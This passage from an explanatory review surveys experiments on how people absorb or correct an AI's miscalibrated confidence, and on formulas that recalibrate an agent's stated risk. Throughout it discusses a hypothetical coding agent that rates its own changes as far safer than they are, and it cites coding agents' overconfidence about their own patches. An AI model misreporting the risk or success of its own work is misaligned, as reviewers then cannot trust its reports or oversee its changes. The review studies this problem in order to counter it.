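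The real conflict is with Stanciu and Fiser. Their participants could see the advisers' confidence and had more than twice as many outcomes as those in the dot experiment, so neither a short experiment nor missing outcomes can explain why they failed to recalibrate. They may have failed because they could see the problem for themselves once they had to choose an adviser, because they lacked practice at judging the advisers, or because they believed the advisers were human. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same overconfident AI and the same outcomes, but asking only one group to predict whether each answer was right. If the group that only watched failed to learn, a reviewer would need to commit to a judgement of each estimate before seeing the result, and reports of past failures would not be enough.

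## The view that exposure changes the reviewer's own confidence

A reviewer who forms her own judgement before she sees an agent's estimate can compare the two. But after she has seen many such estimates, her judgement may have moved towards them, and an optimistic agent will then look less optimistic to her than it is. Several experiments have found such shifts in people's confidence or answers. In one, the shift made people better calibrated.

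### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 people in *As Confidence Aligns*. Li and Yang also worked on the photo experiments. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and said how sure they were. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. With the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so its confidence had almost no bias. Without help, people were right about 64% of the time.

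The gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank while they worked with it. After they stopped working with it, the gap widened a little but stayed smaller than at the start. These changes were modest, at 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, so the AI wasn't simply making everyone more confident. The effect was similar whether people took the AI's advice, shared the decision with it or only watched it decide.

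Half of the participants found out after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence also moved towards the AI's, but by the last stage the remaining change was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), while the change among participants without feedback was (p < 0.001). Feedback seems to bring people's confidence back towards their own accuracy.

The AI's confidence fit its own accuracy but was too high for the people working with it. While they worked with it, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so any move towards its 80% confidence took them further from their own accuracy. An AI that is better at a task than people are can therefore make them overconfident without being overconfident itself.

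When the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorly calibrated confidence accepted less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Li and colleagues think this is because most of them had become too sure of their own answers. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that an engineer who absorbs her agent's confidence might trust her own quick check of a change too much.

The experiment had no group that worked without an AI, and everyone saw the same level of AI confidence. Since most people started below 80%, anything else that raised their confidence, such as practice, would also have narrowed the gap.

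### A cautious AI that improved people's calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint by Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), avoided this problem by showing different groups the same AI with different levels of confidence. Its 300 participants were novices who estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each one, and then another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each one instead. In the last phase they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, and better estimates gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

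The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human annotators' probability judgements. Another group saw the same probabilities after a log-odds correction had made them well calibrated. More than 80% of the corrected probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

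Only the cautious display improved people's later calibration. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the group that saw the cautious display, it fell from about .063 to .041, equivalent to being off by 20 percentage points on every judgement instead of 25. The cautious display had an error of .036, so people ended up nearly as well calibrated as the AI they had watched. The well-calibrated display had an error of .005, but the people who saw it didn't improve.

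The log-odds formula from earlier can also measure the novices' overconfidence by converting their stated probabilities into the frequencies that outcomes support. A slope of 1 means a person is neither overconfident nor underconfident. The group with the cautious display began with a slope of 0.29. Leaving aside a small lean towards "non-blast", a cell they called 90% likely to be a blast was really about 65% likely to be one. Their slope later rose to 0.55, so the same stated 90% then corresponded to about 77%.

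Outcomes alone did little to reduce the other two groups' overconfidence. Everyone saw 100 correct answers before encountering the AI, yet these groups were almost as overconfident in the last phase as they had been during that feedback. In the dot experiment, most people learned to correct for much of an AI's overconfidence after seeing 50 outcomes, so learning to correct one's own may be harder.

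### A general shift towards caution

The novices could have improved by becoming less sure about every cell, or by learning which cells were hard and becoming less sure about those. Only the second change improves discrimination.

Most of the evidence suggests a general shift. All three groups started with close to 70% of their classifications right and gained three to four percentage points. Discrimination improved slightly in the group with the cautious display, but not reliably more than in the others.

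Hegeman and colleagues also devised a more direct test. They fitted the log-odds formula to each person's judgements before and after exposure to the AI, and used it to replace each stated probability with the one the outcomes supported. If a person had only become less sure of all her judgements, this correction would undo the change, and the two sets of corrected probabilities would look alike. If she had learned which cells were hard, her later set would have more values near 0% and 100% and would support better decisions.

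The later probabilities were barely more spread out, and the increase was about the same in the group that had never seen a probability as in the other two. People had picked up the AI's general level of certainty but hadn't learned when to be certain. The researchers added this test after planning the experiment and read the result from a graph, so it can't rule out a little learning about particular cells.

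However, people didn't copy whatever level of certainty they saw. Just under half of the novices' first judgements were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, a far smaller share than in the well-calibrated display. Moving towards that display would have made their judgements more extreme, but they didn't change. They may have held back because they remembered their mistakes, or because confident errors would hurt their chance of a bonus. They may also have been reasoning sensibly. If an AI that is right 94% of the time hesitates over a cell, a novice who is right 70% of the time should probably hesitate too, but the AI's certainty gives her no similar reason to be more confident in her own judgement.

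### What people take from good and bad advice

People can also learn from advisers how to make better estimates of their own. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had students estimate quantities such as the distance between two European capitals, then see another person's estimate and revise their own. They examined whether students' initial estimates on the next question, made before seeing any advice on it, improved.

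In one experiment, students' first estimates improved when they had a good adviser. Students advised by the best of 76 earlier participants cut their average error from about 62% of the true distance to 34%. Students with the worst adviser, whose average error was 146%, showed no significant change. Neither result depended on whether the students knew how good their adviser was.

Schultze and colleagues varied how accurate the advice was, but not whether it erred in one consistent direction, so their result doesn't rule out lasting harm from consistently optimistic advice. Some of the worst adviser's estimates were probably so far off that students could see they were wrong. The researchers warn that poor advice might do damage if it is plausible, and an AI's optimistic estimate can be plausible, such as a 2% risk of failure for a server change.

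The students learned something similar to what the novices learned from the cautious AI. They improved mostly by gaining a better sense of scale, such as whether their distances were generally too long, and got little better at ranking the distances against one another. If people pick up a general level most easily, an agent whose general level is wrong is a poor example to learn from.

### Biases that people absorb from an AI

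In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested advice that erred in one direction. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving from left to right, then saw an AI's estimate, which was 25 points too high on average. During 30 trials with this AI, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 beforehand. They gave each estimate before seeing the AI's, so they weren't copying its answer to that trial. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the bias averaged 5 points, about a fifth of the AI's error, and grew as the session went on. An accurate AI reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

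In another of their experiments, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but the AI called about 65% of them sad. People again answered before they saw the AI's answer, and their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% to 61% by the end. It rose less when the researchers told people the AI was a human.

In both experiments, the researchers measured the bias while people were still seeing the AI's answers. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was right except on samples with 40% dark cells, where it was always wrong. With its help, people misclassified an average of 2.2 of ten such samples, compared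 with 0.7 for people working alone. People who had used the AI repeated its errors when they later worked without it.

The same researchers measured the size of this carry-over in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Before the task, they gave groups of students, 175 in total, different information about the AI's accuracy. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong. For comparison, the last column shows their errors on the reverse samples (60% dark cells), on which the AI had been right.

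| What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it had gone | Errors on reverse samples after it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% | 5% |

Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy made 16 points more errors on the samples it used to get wrong than on the reverse ones. For students who had read that 20% of its advice was wrong, the difference was 2 points. The differences between the groups once the AI was gone could have been chance, so they don't establish that this single sentence protected students.

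The warning in the second photo experiment made people reject the AI's good advice, but knowing that the AI could be wrong didn't have this effect on the students. This is probably because the students could check the answer by looking carefully at the sample, while people in the photo experiment often couldn't recognise the city. In a further experiment, a general warning about errors and bias gave some protection, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had never had its help.

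In the 2023 study, people extended the AI's bias to new samples that were half dark and half light, but this didn't clearly recur in 2026. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy classified such samples in the direction of its bias 54% of the time, too close to an even split to show a bias. People may carry over the bias only to cases much like those the AI got wrong.

### What could happen to a reviewer's sense of risk

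Suppose the engineer correctly believes that changes of a certain kind fail 10% of the time, but her agent keeps rating their risk at 2%. If her own estimate moved a fifth of the way toward the agent's, as people's estimates did with the moving dots, it would fall to a little over 8%. The agent would then seem about six points too optimistic instead of eight, so she would discount its figures too little. She would also slightly underestimate the risk of changes she assessed without it.

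A shift of this size would matter most if she had little besides her own sense of risk to judge the agent by. Ten in every hundred of these changes would still fail, whatever she came to believe. If she counted the failures, she could correct both the agent's estimate and her own. Carry-over was weaker among people who got feedback on their income predictions, which suggests that seeing outcomes helps even when nobody counts them.

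But none of these experiments tested an AI's estimates of its own risk. The AI and the person answered the same question about an income, a cell or a set of dots. An engineer might be warier of an agent assessing its own work, or she might defer to it because it has more information about what it did.

The evidence that confident figures make people overconfident is also mixed. In the income task, people's confidence seemed to rise towards the AI's, but in the blood-cell task a very confident display left novices no worse than before. A cautious display had the clearest effect on later calibration, which it improved. An agent that stated higher risks than its record justified might therefore make an overconfident reviewer more careful, although the best figure for training her may not be the best one for her current decision. Hegeman and colleagues think that the benefit depends on the match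 between the display and the learner. If the engineer's sense of risk were already accurate, the same cautious figures could make her reject safe changes.

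## The view that the estimate should be corrected before anyone reads it

The engineer wouldn't have to learn to correct the agent's estimate if her company corrected it before she saw it. The agent would still state 2%, but a program would compare that figure with the outcomes of past changes and show her 10%.

Some of the evidence favours correcting the estimate first. In the dot experiment, people learned where to draw a line in the middle of the scale but read a stated 90% as 99%. A formula can be accurate near the ends of the scale too, if it is fitted to outcomes from there. A company can also pool the outcomes of every engineer's shifts, while each engineer mostly knows her own. And new reviewers wouldn't have to find out how optimistic the agent is by approving changes that cause outages.

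Ordinary experience may not teach reviewers much. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied six months of records from an accounting platform run by their employer, Docyt. Its model sorts each transaction into a category, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the result. The share of bookkeepers' corrections that no colleague later overturned stayed between 98.5% and 99.4%, from their first week with a client to beyond their sixteenth. Those scores left little room to improve, and the measure doesn't show how bookkeepers read the model's confidence. But Sinha and Pandey point out that time on the job didn't give bookkeepers the regular feedback on outcomes that other research has found can improve calibration.

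### Fitting a curve to past outcomes

To build a correction, the company needs a record that pairs each past estimate with what happened. Suppose it has 1,000 changes by the agent:

| Stated risk | Changes | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| 2% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 5% | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The simplest correction, called binning, is to replace each stated risk with the failure rate of the changes that received it, so 2% becomes 10%. This works well when each group is large but is unreliable for small groups. If only ten changes had a stated risk of 5% and none failed, binning would turn 5% into 0%, which is lower than the 10% it gives for a stated risk of 2%. Isotonic regression avoids this by merging neighbouring groups until the corrected risks never fall as the stated ones rise. Here it would merge the ten changes with the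 400 rated at 2%, and give both groups a risk of 40 in 410, or 9.8%.

Another method fits the log-odds formula, with its two numbers b and w, to the whole record at once. The usual way to score a pair of values is to give each change a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to what happened. If the formula gives a change a 2% risk of failing, the penalty is 3.9 if the change fails and 0.02 if it succeeds. For the 400 changes in the second row, a 2% risk for every change gives a total penalty of 164, and a 20% risk gives 145. A 10% risk gives 130, the lowest possible total for that row.

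A computer searches for the b and w with the lowest total penalty over all four rows. For this record, b is about 0.9 and w about 0.8. A stated 2% has log-odds of −3.9. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding 0.9 gives about −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. The curve also corrects figures the agent has never stated before, so a stated 3% would become 13%. The points in a real record would be less tidy. They would scatter around the curve or might not follow it at all.

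### Why the ranking stays the same

The corrected risks in this example are 6%, 10%, 19% and 30%, in the same order as the stated ones. Like any other discount, the formula corrects calibration but not discrimination, so if the agent gives a dangerous change a lower risk than a safe one, its corrected risk will also be lower.

The accounting platform is a larger example. Sinha and Pandey measured discrimination with the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If the company checked every prediction whose confidence was below some cutoff, raising the cutoff would catch more of the wrong predictions but also mean checking more of the right ones. The curve plots the share of wrong predictions caught against the share of right ones checked, and the area under it equals the discrimination score used so far.

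The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.662. Recalibrating it corrected its overall level but raised the AUROC only to 0.672. A correction curve that always rises would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the small gain probably comes from a detail of the fitting, such as giving neighbouring figures the same corrected value. A separate score, which Sinha and Pandey call the model's self-knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.845.

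This score is also a formula trained on past outcomes, but it uses more than the model's confidence. It includes how often bookkeepers had confirmed predictions for the same vendor, category and client, and how unusual the amount was for that vendor. Sinha and Pandey tested it on past transactions from clients whose records they hadn't used for training. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of the transactions in the lowest-scoring 20%. The other 80% still contained 29.1% of all errors, compared with 36.3% when the researchers ranked transactions by the model's confidence instead. So the gain on past records was smaller than one might expect from the two AUROC values. The researchers left a trial in the live system for a later study.

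Sinha and Pandey attribute the gain to better calibration, but their figures suggest it came from more information, because recalibrating the confidence barely helped, while the score that included vendor and client histories did much better. Their measure of correctness is also imperfect, since it counts a prediction as right if a bookkeeper left it unchanged, even if the bookkeeper missed an error. The model's confidence was a number from inside a classifier, which may behave differently from a probability that a language model states in words.

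The engineer's company could add information in the same way. Suppose 300 of the 400 changes rated at 2% were routine, and 12 of them failed. The other 100 affected a database, and 28 of them failed. A formula that uses only the stated risk turns 2% into 10% for both kinds. One that also uses the kind of change gives 4% for routine changes and 28% for database changes, so an engineer with a 25% limit would stop the database changes.

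### Showing the record beside the estimate

A company could also leave the 2% on the screen and show the agent's record next to it. The reviewer would then make the correction herself, but she wouldn't have to learn its size from experience.

Smith and Koonce (2023), in *Can Investors Adjust for Managerial Bias?*, tested a financial version of this problem in three experiments. Companies often forecast their own earnings per share, and some are consistently biased. If a company forecasts $1.31 and its past forecasts were five cents too high, an investor who adjusts fully will expect $1.26. Smith and Koonce varied whether participants learned about the bias in words or as a number, and whether they gave their own judgement in the same form.

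People corrected best when they were told the bias as an amount of earnings per share and gave their judgement in the same unit. Even then, some people didn't fully correct, although they only had to subtract five cents. In an earlier version of the paper, *Can Investors Fully Adjust for Known Biases in Manager Communications?*, being told the bias as a number seemed to be enough to correct people's investment decisions, but not their earnings estimates. That version attributes the difference to people giving the company the benefit of the doubt until an investment was at stake.

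This may help explain why verbal warnings about an overconfident AI did so little good in the photo experiment. Telling the engineer that "this agent tends to be optimistic" describes the bias without putting a number on it. "The odds of failure are 5.4 times what it states" gives a number, but she would have to convert it if she thinks in percentages. "Of the 400 changes it rated at 2%, 40 failed" is closest to what worked for investors. The display would have to change with the stated risk, since the right correction is eight percentage points at 2% and twenty at 10%. Nobody in these experiments had to make a correction that varied like this, so reviewers might do worse than the investors did.

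### Optimism-bias uplifts in British public projects

Planners of railways, roads and other public works tend to underestimate costs, so since 2003 the British Treasury has required large projects to correct their estimates for this optimism. The method is called reference class forecasting, and the adjustment is called an optimism-bias uplift.

Officials first collect finished projects similar to the new one. To find each project's overrun, they divide the actual cost by the estimated cost and subtract one. The estimate excludes any allowance for risk, so that they don't count it twice. They then use the spread of overruns to choose an uplift, according to how sure they want to be that the budget will be enough. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy, updated the figures for the Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).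 The table shows overruns against the estimates in the full business case, the last of three approval stages. The averages leave out the 5% of projects with the highest overruns and the 5% with the lowest.

| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Median overrun | 80% of projects were at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
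| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

A rail project with an estimated cost of £100 million would need a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. The planners' arguments about why their railway is different don't affect these figures.

Bypassing the planner's judgement is a strength if planners understate costs on purpose to win approval. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes a disagreement about this between Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist behind the method, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought it into urban planning. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman thought it would work there too, as long as an independent body did the checking, because it doesn't rely on the planner's judgement. A formula for correcting an AI agent's estimates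 would likewise not require knowing why they are too low.

Park's results support Kahneman's view. Large British projects overran by 38% on average before the rule and 5% after it. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, which hadn't adopted the method, missed theirs by 17%.

The comparison over time has weaknesses. The 38% comes from a Treasury review published in 2002, and the government no longer has the records of the older projects, so Park couldn't check them against the later ones. An uplift can also reduce overruns without making any project cheaper. If a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, its overrun is 38%. With a 31% uplift, the budget would have been £131 million and the overrun only 5%. That is still an improvement, because the government would have known more accurately what it was agreeing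 to pay.

Six in ten of the IT projects had no overrun, but a minority went so far over budget that the average overrun was 42%. A uniform uplift of 42% would be about right for the total but badly wrong for most projects, and it wouldn't identify the ones likely to go over budget.

Park also reports two objections from other researchers. Planners who know that officials will raise their estimates may submit even lower ones, and managers who receive a generous budget may spend it. The first objection could apply to an AI agent if its developers keep training it to win approvals. The old curve would then no longer fully correct its estimates.

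### When accurate figures don't produce the best decisions

Even if a formula produces the right number, people may not use it well. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) improved people's answers by making fairly well-calibrated advice overconfident.

Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" was really an average of earlier participants' answers and was right about 80% of the time. People changed their responses only about half the time.

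Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how people would react to advice. They then used it to search for the display that would lead to the best final answers. Their display formula, written for the answer the advice favoured, was:

log-odds(shown) = β + α × log-odds(original)

This formula has the same form as the one for a reader's perceptions, but it changes the figure on the screen. With α = 1 and β = 1, an original confidence of 60% appears as 80%. The search produced a large β, so even weak advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

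The exaggerated display improved accuracy on nearly all four tasks. In a follow-up in the United Kingdom, people who saw it were 8.5 percentage points more accurate on paintings and 1.7 points more accurate on photographs of cities than people who saw the original advice. When the British and American results are pooled, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

However, the advice was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities. Earlier participants working alone had managed 64% and 71%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. An agent that understates its risk already makes its proposals look too attractive, and exaggerating its confidence further would be dangerous. Participants also never found out whether individual answers were right, so they couldn't learn that the display was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept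 that the inflated display misleads people and say their method isn't ready for practical use. For the engineer, the study supports only the narrower point that the figure with the best effect on a decision depends partly on how its reader reacts.

### Calibrated advice that people couldn't use well

A later study changed what people knew instead of distorting the AI's estimates. In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had people play 24 rounds of a card game, each with a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of one drawn at random from the pile, and said how likely it was to be red. Then they saw the AI's probability of red, could revise their guess, and found out what the card was.

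The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each figure it gave, one pile had more red cards than that and another had fewer, and the two averaged to the AI's figure. Each group had about 100 people, and the groups differed in which 21 cards they saw. One group saw a fair sample. For another, the game skewed the sample away from the AI's figure, exaggerating the real difference between the pile and that figure. For a third, it skewed the sample towards the AI's figure and past it. When the pile was redder than the AI's figure, these people tended to see too few red cards, so they got the wrong impression of whether the figure was too high or too low.

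Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the difference as one of alignment. If the AI's figure and the person's own confidence both go up, the real chance of red shouldn't go down. They measure the worst violation of this rule with the maximum alignment error:

maximum of P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′), for a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are two of the AI's figures, and h and h′ are two levels of the person's confidence. The error was 0.06 with fair samples, 0.10 with samples tilted away from the AI's figure and 0.20 with samples tilted towards it. An error of 0.20 means that in the worst case, red was 20 percentage points less likely even though neither the AI nor the person was less confident in it.

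When people's first guess wasn't the more common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 points more likely than those in the worst-aligned group to switch to it after seeing the AI's figure. Alignment made almost no difference when the first guess was already the best one. Calibration can't explain the gap, because the figures shown to the worst-aligned group had the smallest measured calibration error of the three, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report in the preprint.

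They also tried to improve the alignment with a formula. Using data from another 302 people, they grouped rounds into four levels by the person's own confidence. Within each level, they divided the AI's figures into five bins and replaced each figure with its bin's average share of red cards. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people's guesses improved by only about two points. For people whose first guess was wrong, the evidence of any improvement was weak.

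A correction could be right on average and still mislead the engineer in the cases where her own judgement matters most. Suppose the agent takes extra precautions only with the changes that look dangerous to her, and its stated risk doesn't reflect those precautions. Among changes with a corrected risk of 10%, the ones that worry her would then fail less often than the others. If she blocked those and approved the rest, she would do worse than if she ignored her worries. To correct for this, the company would have to record her own estimate before showing her the agent's.

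Better alignment might also make learning easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best way to combine the two confidences can be learned more efficiently when alignment is perfect. In tests on data from two human studies, assuming perfect alignment could still help when alignment was only approximate. The learner is an algorithm, so people may not get the same benefit.

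### Correcting the same estimate twice

A formula can also lead reviewers to correct an estimate twice if they have already learned to adjust it themselves. Suppose the engineer has worked with the agent for a year and has learned to add 1.7 to the log-odds of its risk estimates, so that she reads 2% as 10%. The company then installs a formula that makes the same correction, and her screen shows 10%. If she doesn't know about the formula, or doesn't trust it, she will apply her usual shift and read the 10% as about 38%. That is above her limit of 25%, so she would stop changes that succeed nine times out of ten.

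The most experienced reviewers would be the most likely to make this mistake because they have learned the most about the agent, whereas a new colleague who took the 10% at face value would be right.

The developer could cause the same problem by fixing the bias in a new version of the agent. If the agent now states 10% where it used to state 2%, the old curve turns that into 30%, and a reviewer who discounts it again takes it to mean 70%. The company would need to refit the curve for each new version and tell reviewers which corrections the figure already includes. Showing the stated 2% beside the record of failures makes it clearer that no one has corrected it yet, but reviewers must then correct it themselves and, like some of the investors, may not do so fully.

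### The formula's need for outcomes

A formula can't correct an agent's estimates without a record of its past estimates and their outcomes, and when most changes succeed, that record contains few failures. Pooling results across reviewers helps, but a newly released agent has no results to pool, and its reviewers also know the least about it at that point.

British officials had a similar shortage of cases and used projects from other countries, so only 18 of the 355 rail projects behind the 2020 figures were British. Oxford Global Projects tested statistically which projects were similar enough to combine, and considered 20 to 30 similar ones enough for useful conclusions. The company would need many more cases, because a server change shows only whether it failed, while a finished railway shows how large its overrun was.

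A company could correct an agent's estimates using records from earlier agents or from other companies that use the same agent. But the bias in those records may run in the opposite direction from the bias in the new estimates, as it would have if Claude Opus 4.8's records had been used to correct Opus 5's estimates on the rebuilt programs.

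## Why a large bias might defeat learning

A company has less need for a formula if its reviewers can learn to correct the AI's estimates themselves. The first difference between the views is over whether a large bias prevents this learning. Li and Steyvers's participants corrected most of an AI's overconfidence within 50 trials, but the traders with the $400 bias never corrected it properly. That failure is puzzling because the $400 bias was, in principle, as easy to learn as the $200 one.

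### What a single forecast revealed

An ideal trader could buy one forecast, see the dividend and subtract the gap between them from the next forecast. If the gap is $400, give or take a random error of about $30, her corrected estimate would contain two random errors of $30, one from each forecast. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be √(30² + 30²), or about $42. Without the correction, it would be √(400² + 30²), or about $401.

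After n forecasts, the ideal trader's typical error is 30 × √(1 + 1/n), which falls to $32 after six. This formula doesn't include the size of the bias, so she learns a bias of $400 as fast as one of $200.

According to the figures Ackert and colleagues list for each period, the forecast in the first period of the first-time markets was $390 too high. A trader who subtracted $390 from each of the other 11 forecasts would typically have been off by $31, and by $72 at worst. She couldn't have known after one period that the gap would stay the same, but buying a second forecast would have given her a good idea.

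### A forecast that looked useless

Real traders may have judged the forecast by whether it had helped so far, rather than by how useful it would be after a correction. The $400 forecast hadn't helped, because its typical error of $401 was no better than the $400 error from guessing the known average of $1,200 every time. The uncorrected $200 forecast had a typical error of $202, about half as large. In the first-time markets, the $200 forecast was closer to the dividend than $1,200 was in nine of the 12 periods, while the $400 forecast was closer in only five.

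Someone who judged the forecast this way could easily give up on it before noticing that it was always wrong by the same amount. The questionnaires partly support this. Traders in the $400 markets called the forecast inaccurate, but they also mentioned 12 times that it gave them a range for trading, so some still found a use for it.

If this explanation is right, learning should become difficult once the bias is about as large as the normal variation in dividends. The 1999 markets can't test this well, because their large bias was exactly one standard deviation. Researchers could repeat them with dividends that have a standard deviation of $800. A forecast with a $400 bias would then have half the error of a guess, and traders should learn to correct it.

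### Whether traders saw enough forecasts

Traders who didn't buy a forecast still saw the dividend, but they couldn't see how wrong the forecast had been. A large bias might therefore discourage people from buying forecasts and so take away their chance to learn how to correct for it.

The purchases don't fit this explanation well. First-time traders in the $400 markets bought an average of 6.4 of the 12 forecasts, and experienced traders bought 6.7, on top of any they had bought in their earlier market. That was plenty to learn a constant bias from, and demand didn't fall as the session went on. Some people may never have bought a forecast, but then others must have bought nearly all 12.

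Ackert and colleagues also repeated their price analysis to allow for how many people bought the forecast in each period. Prices were closer to the corrected forecast when there were more buyers (p = 0.027), but the conclusions about bias and experience didn't change.

### Doubts about the other traders

A price can stay wrong even when some traders know how to correct it. Suppose a trader works out that a certificate is worth $675 while others are paying $1,000. She should sell, but she starts with only two certificates. If traders could sell only what they held, as is common in such experiments, she could no longer push the price down once she had sold both. The high bids might also make her doubt her calculation.

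The 2008 experiment supports this explanation, because experienced traders corrected the large bias once the forecast was public. *Asset Prices and Informed Traders' Abilities* also supports it, reporting that markets needed more capable buyers when the forecast was biased. In six of the 36 first-time periods with the $400 bias, fewer than two untaxed traders bought the forecast, so there was little competition to correct the price. However, Ackert and colleagues got the same results when they left those periods out. Doubts about other people can't explain everything, because the individuals in the 1997 study also had much more trouble with the large bias.

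### Correcting in the right direction but stopping too soon

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. According to one account, people start from the number, adjust in the right direction and stop too early. A trader who saw a forecast of $1,056 might lower it to $900 when the correct adjustment is to $656.

There is good evidence that people tend to adjust too little for bad advice. Traders who misused the biased forecasts in 2004 usually made this mistake. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in four experiments that people moved their estimates even towards advice of no value (*On the inability to ignore useless advice*).

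Experts also give an AI's number a lot of weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's number influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, experts changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. But as Rosbach and colleagues point out, giving half the weight to a well-meant, independent opinion is generally rational. These results therefore don't prove that the experts adjusted too little.

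Psychologists also disagree about how anchoring works. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, as that model requires. The anchor may also be a person's own first estimate rather than the adviser's number. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes research suggesting that people stay too close to their first estimate. An engineer who already thinks a change is risky might then raise her estimate of its safety too little after seeing the agent's figure.

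The traders' results are a more direct problem for the anchoring explanation. Experienced traders removed nearly all of the $200 bias, but prices in the experienced $400 markets were consistent with a correction of only about $130. If the traders had only stopped adjusting too soon, they should have subtracted at least as much from the larger bias as from the smaller one. Anchoring might explain why a correction is incomplete, but something else must have made the traders correct less when the bias was larger.

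People can also know about an adviser's bias and still fail to allow for it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but on average 20 percentage points more confident. In the first experiment, participants did 54 trials with each adviser and saw the right answer every time.

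Participants in Zonca and colleagues' experiments adapted to the differences between advisers, but they gave their own judgement too much weight and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual answers. These errors persisted in a second experiment, in which participants received a description of each adviser and feedback on their own past performance. The traders may also have known that their forecast was too high but failed to use that knowledge properly each time, although subtracting a constant is an easier task. Zonca and colleagues didn't vary the size of the overconfidence, so their results can't show whether it matters.

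### Comparing the sizes of AI biases

The traders' prices, their comments and the 1997 results all fit the idea that people give up on forecasts that look useless. This idea can also be tested against figures for AI.

The coding agents' biases were larger than any that people faced in the photo and dot experiments. Measured as a shift in log-odds, the bias was 0.54 for the overconfident AI in the photo experiments and 1.0 for the one in the dot experiment, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 for the coding agents' finished patches.

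The Brier score shows whether the uncorrected figures are useful, which the shift does not. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. This is the same squared error used for dividends, applied to outcomes that either happen or don't.

Suppose someone gives every Gemini patch a 77% chance of success, which was Gemini's average estimate. The error is 0.23 for the 22% that succeed and 0.77 for the rest:

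0.22 × 0.23² + 0.78 × 0.77² = 0.47

Someone who always states the real success rate of 22% does much better:

0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² = 0.17

This comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because any other fixed figure scores worse than the real success rate. Gemini's estimates varied from patch to patch, which could have made them useful. But Kaddour and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.65 for its actual estimates, which is worse still. Most were close to 100%, and the score penalises confident errors heavily. GPT scored 0.40 and Claude 0.36, but they would have scored 0.23 and 0.20 by always stating their success rates.

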